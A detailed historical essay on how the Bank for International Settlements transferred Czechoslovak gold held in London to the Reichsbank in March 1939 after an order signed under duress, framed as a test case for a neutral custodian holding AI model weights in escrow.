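# The Bank for International Settlements and the 1939 transfer of Czechoslovak gold: a test case for a neutral custodian of AI weights

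## What is the BIS, and why was Czechoslovak gold held in its name in London?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is a bank in Basel, Switzerland, that central banks own and use. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, it carried out an order to move 23.1 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold held in London to the account of the Reichsbank, the German central bank. A neutral institution that holds AI models for several states would face a similar problem, because the states cannot guard the models themselves and a stronger power may one day want them.

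Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that make an AI model work; anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Weight escrow means depositing those numbers with a third party, who releases them, or access to them, once agreed conditions are met. The third party is a custodian, an institution that holds an asset for someone else. Custodians' duties differ widely. A banker's mandate is the duty to carry out a valid order from the customer named on the account. A trustee has a heavier duty, to act in the interest of named beneficiaries and not merely obey valid orders. The beneficiary is the party for whose good the custodian holds the asset, in this case a state, its people or its central bank.

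A banker and a trustee would usually treat a deposit the same way, but when a customer signs an order under threat, the banker may have a valid instruction to do what a trustee ought to refuse.

### A bank for reparations

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) was created to handle German reparations for the First World War, and its name comes from that role. In 1929 a committee of financial experts drew up the Young Plan, a schedule of annual payments intended to settle reparations permanently. Governments adopted the plan at The Hague on 20 January 1930. On the same day, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom signed a convention with Switzerland to set up the BIS, which would collect the payments and divide them among the creditors. It opened in Basel on 17 May 1930.

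According to the BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997), its founding shareholders were the central banks of those six countries, with a seventh place for the US Federal Reserve. A group of private American banks, including J. P. Morgan & Company, stood in for the Federal Reserve at the founding, and it did not take up its rights until 1994. Nineteen more European central banks bought shares within two years. Czechoslovakia's was evidently among them, since during the war the BIS owed dividends to the central bank of Bohemia-Moravia, the German name for the occupied Czech lands.

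Shareholders had little influence over the BIS. The Bank of England remarked in its internal history of the war years that the directors controlled the bank, not the shareholders. According to the BIS, its board in the 1930s consisted of the governors of the central banks of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with their alternates, and representatives for the Bank of Japan. Germans therefore served alongside directors from France, Belgium and Britain, which had fought Germany in the First World War and would soon fight it again. Czechoslovakia had no seat, while Britain had two. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, sat by right and nominated a second director, Sir Otto Niemeyer, who was also from the Bank of England. Niemeyer chaired the BIS board from May 1937 to May 1940, so he was chairman in March 1939, when the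 BIS kept Czechoslovakia's gold in the Bank of England's vault.

The founders gave the BIS three jobs. One was to act as a trustee, in the full sense, for German reparations. Under the *Agreement regarding the Complete and Final Settlement of the Question of Reparations* (1930), the main Hague treaty, Germany handed its certificate of debt to the BIS "as Trustee for the Creditor Powers", and a separate trust agreement governed how the BIS would receive, manage and distribute the annuities. A moratorium suspended the payments in 1931, and the Lausanne Agreement ended them in July 1932. The BIS remained trustee of the Young Loan, a bond issue of 1930, and still held a large sum that the reparations plan had required it to invest in Germany. In September 1939 those investments stood at 294 million Swiss gold francs, more than half of its assets.

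The BIS's second job was to give central bankers a place to meet. Governors came to Basel every month, and the Bank of England, which had largely invented the idea, valued the meetings highly.

The third was to act as a bank for central banks, and after 1932 this was most of its daily business. The BIS took deposits of gold and currency, bought and sold both, and made short-term advances. It could not lend to governments or open current accounts for them, and its statutes required every operation to conform with the monetary policy of the central bank whose market or currency was involved. It came to specialise in gold, and in the financial year 1936–37 alone it exchanged or transported nearly 100 tonnes. From October 1938, as war approached, it shipped about 130 tonnes to New York for eight European central banks, including those of Poland, France and Britain but not that of Czechoslovakia.

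The National Bank of Czechoslovakia, the country's central bank, was an ordinary banking customer of the BIS, and the BIS's duty to it was closer to a banker's mandate than to a trustee's duty. The BIS did act as a trustee under the Young Plan, but that trust covered German annuities. The BIS's statutes, reprinted in its *Basic Texts* (2019), still list deposits from central banks separately from deposits under trustee agreements with governments.

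### What governments promised not to do

Reparations money would be held in a Swiss city and pass through the markets of countries that distrusted one another, any of which might be tempted to seize the part within its reach. The founders protected the bank with immunity, a treaty promise by states not to seize, block or restrict its assets and operations, and ended up writing that promise three times.

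Article X of the Hague agreement contains the first version of this immunity. In it, seventeen governments, including those of Germany and Czechoslovakia, declared that the bank, its property and the deposits in its care would be "immune from any disabilities and from any restrictive measures". The article's examples include censorship, requisition, confiscation, reprisals and bans on exporting gold, and the immunity applies in war as well as in peace. The British Treasury therefore could not freeze a BIS account in London merely because it objected to where the gold was going.

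Switzerland made much the same promise in Article 10 of the charter it granted the bank, and also ruled out expropriation and limits on importing gold. It promised not to repeal or amend the charter without the agreement of the other signatories. The bank's statutes override any conflicting Swiss law, present or future.

The 1930 texts protected deposits that customers had entrusted to the BIS, but the BIS kept its customers' gold in other banks' buildings. It was therefore unclear whether the texts protected a third country's gold that the Bank of England held in London on the BIS's behalf. The Brussels Protocol of 30 July 1936 settled the point. Its signatories conceded in the preamble that the earlier articles "only imperfectly express the intention of the contracting Parties". Under Article 1, whatever another institution holds for third parties in the BIS's name, on its instructions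 or for its account has the same immunity as if it were on the BIS's own premises. Czechoslovakia's gold at the Bank of England closely matched this description.

The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Protocol regarding the Immunities of the Bank of International Settlements* (1936) shows that France ratified this wider promise on 19 March 1937, the United Kingdom on 6 April and Switzerland on 24 May. Italy signed only on 22 March 1939, a week after German troops entered Prague. The record has no entry for Czechoslovakia, and none for Germany until West Germany acceded in 1956. So in March 1939 the protocol bound Britain, where the gold was held, but not Germany, which wanted it. Germany was bound only by the 1930 agreement, which protected deposits with the BIS from seizure and similar measures on the territory of any of its parties, including Britain.

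A more serious limit is that all three texts restrain governments but have no rule for when the depositor itself orders the gold moved. Nor do they distinguish a depositor acting freely from one acting under military occupation. The immunity that kept Britain and Switzerland from taking a depositor's gold also kept them from intervening to save it.

### Bars, accounts and the custody chain

The BIS offered its customers two kinds of gold account. With an earmarked account, the custodian set aside specific bars for one depositor, so a central bank that put 100 bars under earmark in London could demand those same 100 bars back. With a sight account, it could demand bars of the same type, up to the total weight of fine gold credited to it, but not any particular bars. In either case, it collected the gold at the central bank where it had made the deposit.

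Sight accounts at the BIS were well suited to payments. By the beginning of 1939, eight central banks, including the Reichsbank, were using them to settle their countries' international postal bills, transferring several hundred kilograms of gold a month between accounts. The BIS offset many claims against one another in its books and moved metal between cities only when a customer needed it there.

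The BIS had no vault, so it kept all its customers' gold with other custodians. It stresses that its Basel offices had no facilities for storing or handling gold in the 1930s, and still had none in 1997.

The National Bank of Czechoslovakia, in Prague, owned the gold that Germany obtained in March 1939 and gave its orders to the custodian, the BIS in Basel. The BIS gave its orders to the Bank of England in London, which was the sub-custodian, meaning that it physically held the gold for the BIS. The Bank of England kept the gold under a number, as the BIS's No. 2 Account. On paper, its customer was the BIS, and the National Bank could not give it instructions about that account. Bank of England officials were fairly sure whose gold it was, but thought it was none of their business.

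The National Bank also held gold directly at the Bank of England, in an account under its own name. The treaty immunities did not cover this account because the Bank of England did not hold that gold for the BIS, and the British government could freeze it like any other foreign deposit in London. The National Bank's two lots of gold at the Bank of England therefore had different legal protection because the accounts were in different names.

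### Czechoslovakia's reserve up to March 1939

Czechoslovakia had almost no reserves when it became independent in 1918. The Czech National Bank's *Establishment of the National Bank of Czechoslovakia* describes how the country built them up from a public collection, a state loan to which citizens could subscribe in hard currency and precious metals, its own mines, and ten tonnes of gold from the liquidation of the Austro-Hungarian Bank. The National Bank opened on 1 April 1926, according to the Czech National Bank's *100th anniversary of the establishment of the National Bank of Czechoslovakia*. Because ordinary people had given some of the metal, Czechs called the reserve the golden treasure of the republic, and losing it hurt more than losing a foreign currency balance would have.

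Czechoslovakia's gold reserve before the war was 96.6 tonnes, according to the Czech National Bank's *The CNB's gold*. *What Happens When You Hand Over Your Gold To The Bank* (Durden, 2015), a pseudonymous blog post and a much weaker source, gives a slightly lower total of 94,772 kilograms but also breaks it down by location. By its figures, only 6,337 kilograms were still in Prague, so about 93 per cent was abroad.

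The gold abroad cannot all have gone to the two accounts at the Bank of England, although Durden says it did. In March 1939 those accounts held about 50 tonnes, 23.1 in the BIS's name and almost 27 in the National Bank's own. About 13 tonnes more had been in Switzerland and Belgium. On these figures, the remaining 25 tonnes or so were either held elsewhere or had left the reserve by March 1939.

The National Bank kept gold in London in the BIS's name partly because central banks found it easier to buy and sell through the BIS's account there. The other reason was the threat from Germany. According to the Czech National Bank's *Iron-bound oak chest with unknown Contents*, the National Bank was preparing for a possible war from the mid-1930s. It built a reserve printing works for banknotes at Harmanec in Slovakia and found lodgings there for evacuated staff. On 19 September 1938 a car left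 Prague Castle for the bank's branch in Žilina, carrying the Bohemian crown jewels in an oak chest, and the branch manager signed for a chest with "unknown contents". Gold in London was further out of the German army's reach than anything in Žilina, so the arrangement was sound protection against the danger the planners had in mind, which was seizure by soldiers.

At the end of that month Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to give Germany the Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's largely German-speaking border region. The jewels went back to Prague in October. The Reichsbank then asked for gold, arguing that part of the reserve had backed the Czechoslovak banknotes circulating in the territory Germany had just taken. Josef Malík, who ran the National Bank's foreign currency department, and his colleague V. Veněk went to Berlin for the talks, and the National Bank gave in.

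How much it surrendered is a matter on which the sources differ. Michálek (2017), in *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, works from the claim that Czechoslovakia filed after the war with the Allied commission in charge of returning looted gold. The claim lists this "Sudeten gold" by place, bar and weight:

| Holder and place | Bars | Fine gold (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, in Bern | 125 | 1,486 |
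| BIS, in Brussels | 47 | 580 |
| Swiss National Bank | 921 | 11,218 |
| Total | 1,093 | 13,284 |

Durden says Germany demanded just over 14.5 tonnes, about 1.2 tonnes more. The lower figure deserves more trust because it comes with bar numbers and a signed declaration by the Czechoslovak finance minister, and because a government claiming compensation had no motive to understate its loss. Both figures could be right if Germany demanded the larger amount and the National Bank met the rest in some other way, but this is a guess. The date is less certain than the weight, since Durden puts the demand in February 1939 without citing a document.

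The BIS had held two of those thirteen tonnes. So before German troops reached Prague, the National Bank, under German pressure, had already ordered the BIS to transfer gold to the Reichsbank, and the BIS had complied. The Czechoslovak delegate to the Allied commission argued in 1948 that the link with Munich was enough to prove duress. But in the winter of 1938–39 a Czechoslovak government in Prague could still have protested to the BIS. By the evening of 15 March 1939 Prague no longer had a Czechoslovak government that could protest, and the 23.1 tonnes in London were still held in the BIS's name.

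## How did the gold pass from Prague's account to the Reichsbank?

German troops entered Prague on 15 March 1939. Friedrich Müller, a Reichsbank official, came with them and went straight to the National Bank, according to *The Gold Chase* (Brown, 2000), an article written to accompany a Czech television documentary. He was the Reichsbank's special commissioner at the National Bank. After the war, the Czechoslovak government told the Allied gold commission, in papers that Michálek summarises, that Müller and a Dr Winkler from the German economics ministry had offices in the National Bank's building and the final word on everything it did. The bank could make no payment abroad without their approval.

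Control of the building brought the Germans little gold. Only about 6.3 tonnes, worth roughly £1.5 million, were in Prague, according to Durden's figures. Foreign custodians held the rest and would release it only on a proper order. Early press reports blurred the distinction between gold in Prague and gold abroad. *Millions in Gold* (1939), published in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald on 18 March, carried a cable from Prague reporting that the Reichsbank had "taken over" gold and foreign exchange worth between £14 million and £18.25 million, or 72 per cent of the reserves. Most of that must have been abroad, and Müller still needed signatures from the people now under his control to get it released.

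### The order of 18 March and the evidence of duress

The order to the BIS is dated Saturday 18 March. František Peroutka, the National Bank's general director, signed it with Josef Malík, who had negotiated over the Sudeten gold. They asked the BIS to transfer to the Reichsbank the gold it held for the National Bank at the Bank of England.

Popular accounts say the signatures were obtained under armed threat. Brown writes that Müller demanded them "at gunpoint". Radio Prague International's *Return of the golden treasure* says he threatened to shoot anyone who refused. A newspaper article reposted by the campaign group CIBUK says armed soldiers went to the bank's offices, where the directors had to send two transfer orders "on pain of death".

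These versions are hard to trace to a witness. Brown's own research was in British government archives, which are good evidence of what the British government did but not of what happened in Prague. He also merges events that were days apart. He has Müller demanding the letters on arrival, but the order to the BIS came three days after the invasion. Müller may still have threatened the directors on any of those days.

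The best evidence comes from Malík, one of the two signatories. He escaped to Paris, and on 13 October 1939 he wrote to the president of the BIS that he and Peroutka had acted under pressure. The president acknowledged the letter on 29 October. Malík wrote within seven months of the event, from a city where the Germans could not yet reach him. He had a motive to excuse himself, but the circumstances support his account, because the country was occupied and a foreign official was running his bank.

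Michálek's summary of the letter mentions pressure but not a gun. In November 1947 the Allied commission asked for testimony from the National Bank officials who had received the explicit order to transfer the gold. The Czechoslovak government replied with copies of the order and of Malík's correspondence with the BIS. It had few witnesses left by then, since Müller was dead, and Malík was also dead by early 1948. A government trying to prove extortion had good reason to mention a gun if it knew of one. This is an argument from silence, and the full letter may contain more than the summary does.

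Müller's later conduct may explain why there is so little written evidence. In June 1940 the Germans took about 6.4 tonnes of gold coins from the National Bank, and according to the Czechoslovak claim, Müller gave that order orally. If he worked the same way in March 1939, he would have left no written threat. The 1940 episode also shows that the bank's staff had reason to be afraid. Konstantin von Neurath, the head of the German occupation administration, justified taking the coins by citing "serious events" that had led to the arrest of a department director and a senior controller at the bank.

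There is good evidence of coercion. A gun may have been used, but this is unproven. The BIS now accepts that the National Bank gave the order under duress, "as it later transpired".

The signatures were genuine, and this mattered more to the BIS in March 1939 than how Müller had obtained them. According to a *Daily Mail* report of 31 May 1939, the BIS stated that its only part in the transaction had been to verify the signature on the request. The BIS could detect a forged signature this way, but not a genuine one given under threat. In the same statement it attributed the request to "the new administration of the Czech National Bank", so by the end of May, at least, it knew that the bank had changed hands. The report is among the London press cuttings in FRASER's *Diary, Book 199* (1939), a US Treasury file that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has put online.

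### Two days at the Bank of England

On 21 March the chief cashier of the Bank of England received a request from the BIS to move about £5.6 million of gold from the BIS's No. 2 Account to its No. 17 Account. The Bank of England made the transfer the same day and moved a small additional amount on the 22nd. Its officials believed that No. 17 was a Reichsbank account, but they were not sure at the time. Both accounts were in the BIS's name, so on the Bank of England's books the gold was still held for the same customer. On 24 March the BIS wrote to the National Bank in Prague that it had carried out the order.

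The Czechoslovak claim puts the transfer at 1,845 bars containing 23,087.304 kilograms of fine gold, which can be checked against the Bank of England's figure using the price of gold. According to the Bank of England's wartime history, the United States fixed the dollar at $35 per fine ounce in February 1934. The claimed weight is about 742,300 troy ounces, or $26.0 million. At the early 1939 exchange rate of roughly $4.68 to the pound, that is £5.55 million. This matches the Bank of England's figure to within rounding, though one record comes from the sub-custodian in London and the other from the owner in Prague.

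### How gold in London became gold in Berlin

The Reichsbank now had 23.1 tonnes of gold in London, and Britain was freezing Czechoslovak assets. The Reichsbank could have shipped the bars to Germany, but a location swap was quicker and less visible. In a location swap, two parties exchange gold in one city for an equal weight in another, without shipping any.

The BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* (1997) lists every such swap that the BIS arranged between June 1938 and May 1945. The accountants Coopers & Lybrand certified the figures. On 23 and 24 March 1939 the Reichsbank made four swaps with the BIS:

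| Date | Reichsbank gives in London | Reichsbank receives | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 287 bars, 3,593.4 kg | 308 bars, 3,600.0 kg | Amsterdam |
| 23 March | 286 bars, 3,592.9 kg | 289 bars, 3,591.6 kg | Brussels |
| 24 March | 400 bars, 5,000.2 kg | 403 bars, 5,001.3 kg | Amsterdam |
| 24 March | 399 bars, 4,993.9 kg | 400 bars, 5,010.7 kg | Brussels |
| Total | 1,372 bars, 17,180.4 kg | 1,400 bars, 17,203.6 kg | |

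The numbers of bars differ because gold bars vary in weight. The total weights of the two sides are within 23 kilograms of each other, or about 0.13 per cent.

The BIS supplied almost none of this gold from its own stock. It matched the Reichsbank's four swaps with four others, two with the Nederlandsche Bank (the Dutch central bank) and two with the National Bank of Belgium. In the first swap in the table, the BIS took 287 bars from the Reichsbank in London and gave the Dutch 287 bars of exactly the same weight there. The Dutch gave the BIS 308 bars in Amsterdam, and the BIS gave the Reichsbank 308 bars of the same weight. The BIS used its own gold only in the first Brussels swap. The Belgians provided 249 of the 289 bars, and the BIS added the other 40 and kept 40 bars in London in return.

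The Dutch and Belgian central banks therefore ended up with 16,677 kilograms of gold in London, worth £4.01 million at the 1939 price. The Bank of England says in its own history that "about £4 million" of the gold from the No. 17 Account went to those two central banks. The figures are close enough to establish that both records describe the same transactions, and that the gold in the BIS's tables came from Prague's account.

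It is unclear whether the Dutch and the Belgians knew where the gold had come from. Either way, the trade suited both sides, because two small countries on Germany's border got gold held overseas, while Germany got gold held a short journey from Berlin. A later answer in the UK Parliament confirms that on 24 March, the second day of the swaps, the British government told the Bank of England about a French communication on the transfer and the government's reply (Hansard, 1939).

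The physical shipments began a week later. On 1 April, 711 bars left Amsterdam for Berlin on the Reichsbank's account. These were plainly the 308 and 403 bars that the Reichsbank had received in the two Amsterdam swaps, since the total weights agree to a hundredth of a gram. Another 432 bars left Brussels for Berlin between 1 and 3 April. They probably came from the 689 that the Reichsbank had just received there, although the numbers match less closely and the Reichsbank may have had other gold in Brussels. Together the two shipments weighed 13,973 kilograms, so nineteen days after the invasion, gold equal to about 60 per cent of the 23.1 tonnes was in Berlin or on its way there.

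The 5.9 tonnes that the Reichsbank did not swap were worth about £1.4 million. According to the Bank of England, the Reichsbank sold them in London, and by 31 March none of the gold transferred to the No. 17 Account remained there.

In its note the BIS presents gold swaps and shipments as part of its normal business. The method was normal, since the BIS had arranged many such swaps for the Reichsbank and other central banks, but the amount was unusual. The eight swaps of 23 and 24 March were the only ones the BIS made that month, and they account for nearly half the weight it swapped in the fifteen months before the war. The direction had also changed. Between June 1938 and February 1939 the Reichsbank had used swaps to bring about 15 tonnes of gold into London from cities on the Continent, but in two days in March it took 17 tonnes out. It most likely did so because it expected the British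 to block German gold next, though no document proves this.

The swaps also help explain why the British public was confused when the story came out in May. The *Daily Mail*'s City editor observed that the bullion export figures showed no shipment to Germany or Switzerland. The *Daily Herald* reported on 27 May that everyone in the City who ought to know believed the gold was still in the Bank of England's vaults, and three days later the *Financial News* dated the transfer to early May. Some of the bars may still have been in the vaults, but they belonged to the Dutch and the Belgians. The Reichsbank's gold had gone to Berlin from two other countries, so it would not have appeared in British export figures.

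The Reichsbank had exchanged or sold the original London bars by the end of March, before the paperwork was finished. On 15 May it opened an account for the National Bank called *Sonderlagerung*, or special storage, and credited it with 1,845 bars weighing 23,087.304 kilograms, the figures for the original bars. It confirmed receipt of the gold to Prague on 12 June. The National Bank went on listing the gold as its property without knowing what was happening to it. Between April 1939 and May 1940 the Reichsbank made the National Bank sell it 12.8 tonnes of this gold for 35.3 million Reichsmarks, so on paper Germany had moved a customer's deposit to a new bank and later bought part of it. According to the Czechoslovak claim, the money was spent on imports meant mainly for German companies and German inhabitants.

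### The second order and the British freeze

In the article that CIBUK reposted, the second of the two orders went directly to the Bank of England. It concerned the nearly 27 tonnes of gold, worth about £6.5 million, that the National Bank held there in its own name. This was more than the BIS held for the National Bank in London, and none of this gold reached Germany.

The exact date of this second order is uncertain, but the British government had acted before it reached London. On Thursday 16 March, the day after the invasion, the MP George Strauss asked Sir John Simon, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, whether he would stop the gold going to the German authorities. According to Hansard, Simon replied that as far as he knew nobody had yet asked for any of it. He added that the government had asked the Bank of England to consult it before making any unusual transfer of Czechoslovak gold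 or money.

In the Commons debate of 22 March, the opposition MP Frederick Pethick-Lawrence dated the request to the weekend of 18–19 March or to Monday 20 March. Simon's answer of 16 March shows that the Bank of England received it earlier. Pethick-Lawrence may have been thinking of the commercial banks, which the government approached later.

The request had no legal force. According to Hansard, Simon told the House on 22 March that every bank had complied, but that their refusal to pay needed Parliament's authority to be valid. Without it, a depositor could have sued them. Hansard also shows that he had presented a bill on 21 March, that the Commons considered its clauses on 23 March, and that it received Royal Assent on 27 March. The Bank of England moved the BIS's gold on the day he presented the bill.

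The first clause of UK Parliament's *Czecho-Slovakia (Restrictions on Banking Accounts) Act, 1939* (1939) barred banks in the United Kingdom from making payments, without the Treasury's written consent, from any account that the Czechoslovak government, a Czechoslovak company or a resident of the country had held on 15 March, the day of the invasion. Nor could anyone who had held gold or securities for such an owner on that date part with them. Because the Act used that date, a later change of ownership or management would not release the assets. The National Bank was a company under Czechoslovak law, so the Act covered the gold held in its own name.

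Pethick-Lawrence called the measure unprecedented in peacetime and asked whether the government had prepared for German retaliation. He also said that when the banks first applied the request, some people who had come to Britain from Czechoslovakia could not withdraw even small sums of their own money for the week's expenses. Simon answered that the power to give written consent was there partly for such cases, and that the Treasury would deal with them on their merits.

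Another MP, Sir A. Lambert Ward, supported the bill and thought the House need not worry about the gold in the National Bank's name. He added that if there had been no earlier balances to block, Simon deserved credit for having "locked the stable door before the horse has escaped". Ward was right about that gold, but the Bank of England had moved most of the BIS's gold the day before he spoke, and the first swaps took place the day after.

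Both lots of gold had been at the Bank of England, and both belonged to the National Bank, which a German commissioner controlled. Only the gold in the BIS's name had treaty immunity, and only that gold reached Germany. One could argue from the Act's wording that the Bank of England indirectly held the BIS's gold "on behalf of" the National Bank. Simon's request of 16 March was broader, covering Czechoslovak gold without mentioning the name on the account. The Bank of England evidently did not apply it to gold in the BIS's name, and the transfer was complete by the time the Act became law. On 2 June The Spectator (1939) complained of a "rather foolish confusion" between the gold that had gone through the BIS, which the Act did not cover, and the gold that Britain had impounded.

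The BIS apparently still gave weight to the name on the account that summer. On 24 August 1939, eight days before Germany invaded Poland, it shipped another 421 bars, weighing 5.2 tonnes, out of London for the National Bank's account, 211 to Bern and 210 to Amsterdam. It is unclear how the BIS came to have this gold in London five months after the March transfer.

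## Who could have stopped the transfer, and why did nobody do so?

The National Bank ordered the transfer on 18 March, and the first bars left Amsterdam for Berlin two weeks later, on 1 April. In that time the order went through the BIS in Basel and the Bank of England in London, and the Bank of France and the British and French governments learned of it. All five had some means of delaying it. The French tried, but they would not act without the British, who refused.

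### Beyen's decision in Basel

Johan Willem Beyen, the Dutch president of the BIS, had to decide first, and he did so quickly. The order was dated Saturday 18 March, and by Tuesday 21 March the BIS had sent its own instruction to London.

Roger Auboin, the BIS's French general manager, wanted to wait. According to a telegram Butterworth sent from the American Embassy in London to the US Treasury on 24 June 1939 (in the Treasury file on FRASER), Beyen, the BIS's president, wanted to honour the order, and its German manager backed him. Butterworth's account was second-hand, but the *Financial News* had also reported on 30 May that French interests at the BIS wanted to await a court ruling. Auboin could not overrule Beyen, but he reportedly contacted Pierre Fournier, the governor of the Bank of France.

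Beyen told a Paris financial paper, in an interview published on 31 May, that the BIS only had to examine whether the order was valid, and that Swiss law did not require it to look into the legitimacy of the National Bank's orders. He said it was not the BIS's business whether Germany had put pressure on the National Bank, and that the BIS had no means of finding out.

The claim about means is weak, because Beyen needed no investigation to learn that German troops were in Prague, and by 18 March newspapers were reporting that the Reichsbank had taken over the National Bank's gold. His argument from Swiss law is better, but a bank may ask questions even when the law does not require it to. Beyen seems to have had doubts about who could speak for the National Bank. The *Financial News* reported that at the BIS's shareholders' meeting he provisionally cast the votes attached to the National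 Bank's 4,000 shares instead of letting the Reichsbank cast them, but he made no similar arrangement for the gold.

It is unclear what the BIS's legal adviser told Beyen, or whether Beyen asked him. Butterworth thought that precedent, including the case of Austria, had favoured paying, as had the tradition that a central banker obeys his customer. He also noted that Beyen had already accepted a post with Lever Brothers and Unilever, which had large German interests, but had no evidence that this affected the decision.

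In his 1949 memoir, Beyen claimed that he had made urgent inquiries, heard nothing back and concluded that the BIS's statutes left him no choice, according to Wrenn's (2022) master's thesis, *The Bank for International Settlements and the Rise of Financial and Political Instability*. The memoir does not name the people he asked, though Wrenn takes one of them to be Fournier. In a letter of December 1941, however, Beyen had written that Fournier "expressly informed" him that he did not want to act. Both versions suit Beyen, since in both the people who could have stopped him failed to do so. The letter is more damaging to Fournier, and it fits Butterworth's report that Fournier was unwilling to act alone.

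The BIS board did not deal with the matter until it met at the end of March, when most of the gold had gone. Fournier then protested vigorously, but Butterworth heard that people took this as an attempt to avoid criticism at home. According to Beyen's letter, Sir Otto Niemeyer, the chairman, was astonished that Fournier, the one man who could have brought the matter to the board, was now complaining. Niemeyer could presumably have done so himself, but there is no evidence that he knew of the order before Beyen carried it out.

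### Norman refuses the French proposals

Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, certainly knew by Wednesday 22 March. The Bank of England's history records that he told the Committee of Treasury, the Bank's senior committee, that day about a telephone message from Fournier. Fournier had proposed that the two governors urge their finance ministries to protest jointly to Beyen against delivering Czechoslovak assets to the Germans or to a German-controlled Czech bank. He had also proposed that the governors themselves ask Beyen to transfer no Czechoslovak assets until the board next met.

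Norman had declined both. He thought it "wrong and dangerous" for the BIS's future for any director to try to influence the president's decisions for political, and especially national, reasons. This had some merit, because if a British director could lobby Beyen on behalf of his country's policy, so could Walther Funk, the German economics minister, who also sat on the board. But Fournier's request for a delay would have put the question to the board itself, and it is hard to see how that threatened the bank's independence.

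Wrenn goes further and says that Norman personally approved the transfer. The Bank of England's history does not support this. It says the chief cashier received the BIS's request on 21 March and carried it out that day, apparently as routine business. The refusal of the French proposals is much better documented than any approval of the transfer.

The Bank of England also misinformed the Treasury. On the afternoon of 21 March, Butterworth asked Waley, a Treasury official, in his office about a report that the Germans had found the National Bank's vaults nearly empty. Waley telephoned Cameron Cobbold, Norman's alternate on the BIS board, who said that, as far as the Bank of England knew, most of the National Bank's gold had been in Prague when the Germans arrived. The Bank of England had begun that day with about half of Czechoslovakia's reserve in its own vaults, more than half of it under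 the National Bank's own name. Cobbold may have been careless or ill-informed, but he had told the Treasury, in effect, that there was little Czechoslovak gold in London. The Bank of England moved most of the BIS's share that same day.

Fournier could have made one threat without Norman. The *Financial News* reported that in 1937, during a dispute over a senior German appointment at the BIS, he had threatened to withdraw the French deposits, which would have forced the BIS to close. He made no such threat in March 1939. The newspaper guessed that Paris did not want to upset its relations with London, which had become much closer since 1937.

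### Had the gold already gone?

The French proposals reached Norman too late to prevent the book entry, unless Fournier telephoned before the chief cashier acted on 21 March, and the Bank of England's history does not give the time of the call. But the book entry only moved the gold from one BIS account to another in the same building. The BIS's list of location swaps and the Bank of England's record of sales show how much time was left:

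| End of day | Gold from Prague's account still the Reichsbank's in London | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 23.1 tonnes | Norman reports that he has refused the French proposals |
| 23 March | 15.9 tonnes | First two swaps with the Reichsbank |
| 24 March | 5.9 tonnes | Last two swaps; the French government approaches London |
| 31 March | None | The Reichsbank has sold the rest |

So when Norman refused, all the gold was still in London and still in the BIS's name. The French told Butterworth that about a quarter of the assets had gone by the time the French government made its request, around 24 March. That figure is too low to describe the book entries, which were already complete, but it is not far from the 31 per cent that the Reichsbank had swapped by the evening of 23 March.

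The swaps gave Beyen another chance to stop the gold. A banker may have to carry out a customer's order, but the BIS was a party to the swaps and could have refused them. It also found the Dutch and Belgian gold needed for the exchange. Beyen could have carried out the order of 18 March in full and still declined to swap. The Reichsbank would then have had to sell 23 tonnes in London or ship it from there. Britain could not legally have banned the export, but the shipments would have taken longer and appeared in the British export figures. Even after the swaps, the bars for Berlin stayed in Amsterdam and Brussels for another week, and the BIS organised their shipment.

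It is less certain that a delay would have saved the gold. The board might have voted to release it at the end of March. But the French wanted a ruling from a Swiss court or the international court at The Hague, and a case lasting five months would have run into the war, when Britain stopped any BIS order that might help Germany.

### What the British Treasury did with the French request

The French government approached the British on 24 March, the day of the last swaps, and the British replied the same day. Sir John Simon, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, confirmed the date of the approach to the Commons on 20 June and said the Treasury had already heard of the matter indirectly (Hansard, 1939). Butterworth writes that the French Embassy made several further attempts, at the Treasury and at the Foreign Office, but the British would not change their position.

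Simon said that the treaties of 1930 and 1936 prevented him from acting. He may well have believed this, but he turned down an ally's request in March on that view of the law and did not consult the Law Officers, the government's senior legal advisers, until the end of May.

The American Embassy saw other motives. In its despatch of 1 June, also in the file on FRASER, it accepted that the gold had immunity, but added that the British government "had no desire unnecessarily to irritate Germany" by pressing the BIS to get a court decision first. By the embassy's account, the Treasury froze other Czechoslovak assets to secure British creditors' claims, though the public took the freeze for retaliation against Hitler. After Austria's annexation, Britain had handed over the Austrian assets and then had nothing to bargain with when British creditors wanted their money. This time the creditors included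 the British government, which had paid a third of the price in advance for guns, gun steel and armour plate from Czech factories. The embassy was in regular contact with the Treasury. Its account explains why ministers quickly froze the gold they could use as security but acted so weakly on the BIS gold, though it does not show that the legal obstacle was a pretext.

### Parliament finds out

The transfer became public on 19 May, when the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Financial News* printed separate stories about it. The *Telegraph* wrongly reported that the Treasury had agreed to release £5 million of Czechoslovak assets. David Lloyd George, the former prime minister, read this on his way to the Commons and used it in a debate. Waley, who had seen only the *Telegraph*'s version, denied it by telephone. Relying on this denial, Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told the House that the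 whole story was a mare's nest. But the *Financial News* story was substantially correct, and Chamberlain's phrase embarrassed the government for weeks.

On 23 May, the MP George Strauss asked whether the BIS had held the gold in trust for the people of Czechoslovakia and had committed a breach of trust with the government's connivance (Hansard, 1939). Simon answered that Strauss had the matter quite wrong, and that the question was whether the Bank of England had to obey the mandate. Simon's answer, which described a banker's duty, was closer to the legal position because the BIS had taken the gold as a banker rather than as a trustee. But Strauss had asked about the BIS, and Simon answered about the Bank of England.

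Frederick Pethick-Lawrence, for the opposition, caught him doing much the same thing in the debate of 26 May (Hansard 1939). He said the main point was what part the British directors had played in the BIS's decision. Simon replied that the directors were not answerable to the government and did not discuss the BIS's affairs with it. He insisted that he would have refused the transfer if he had had the power. Another member, Gurney Braithwaite, defended the principle that a bank must produce a depositor's money even if the manager knows the depositor wants it for an immoral purpose. Yet he also compared handing over money under duress to a bank robbery, and he wanted Britain and France to withdraw their deposits from the BIS.

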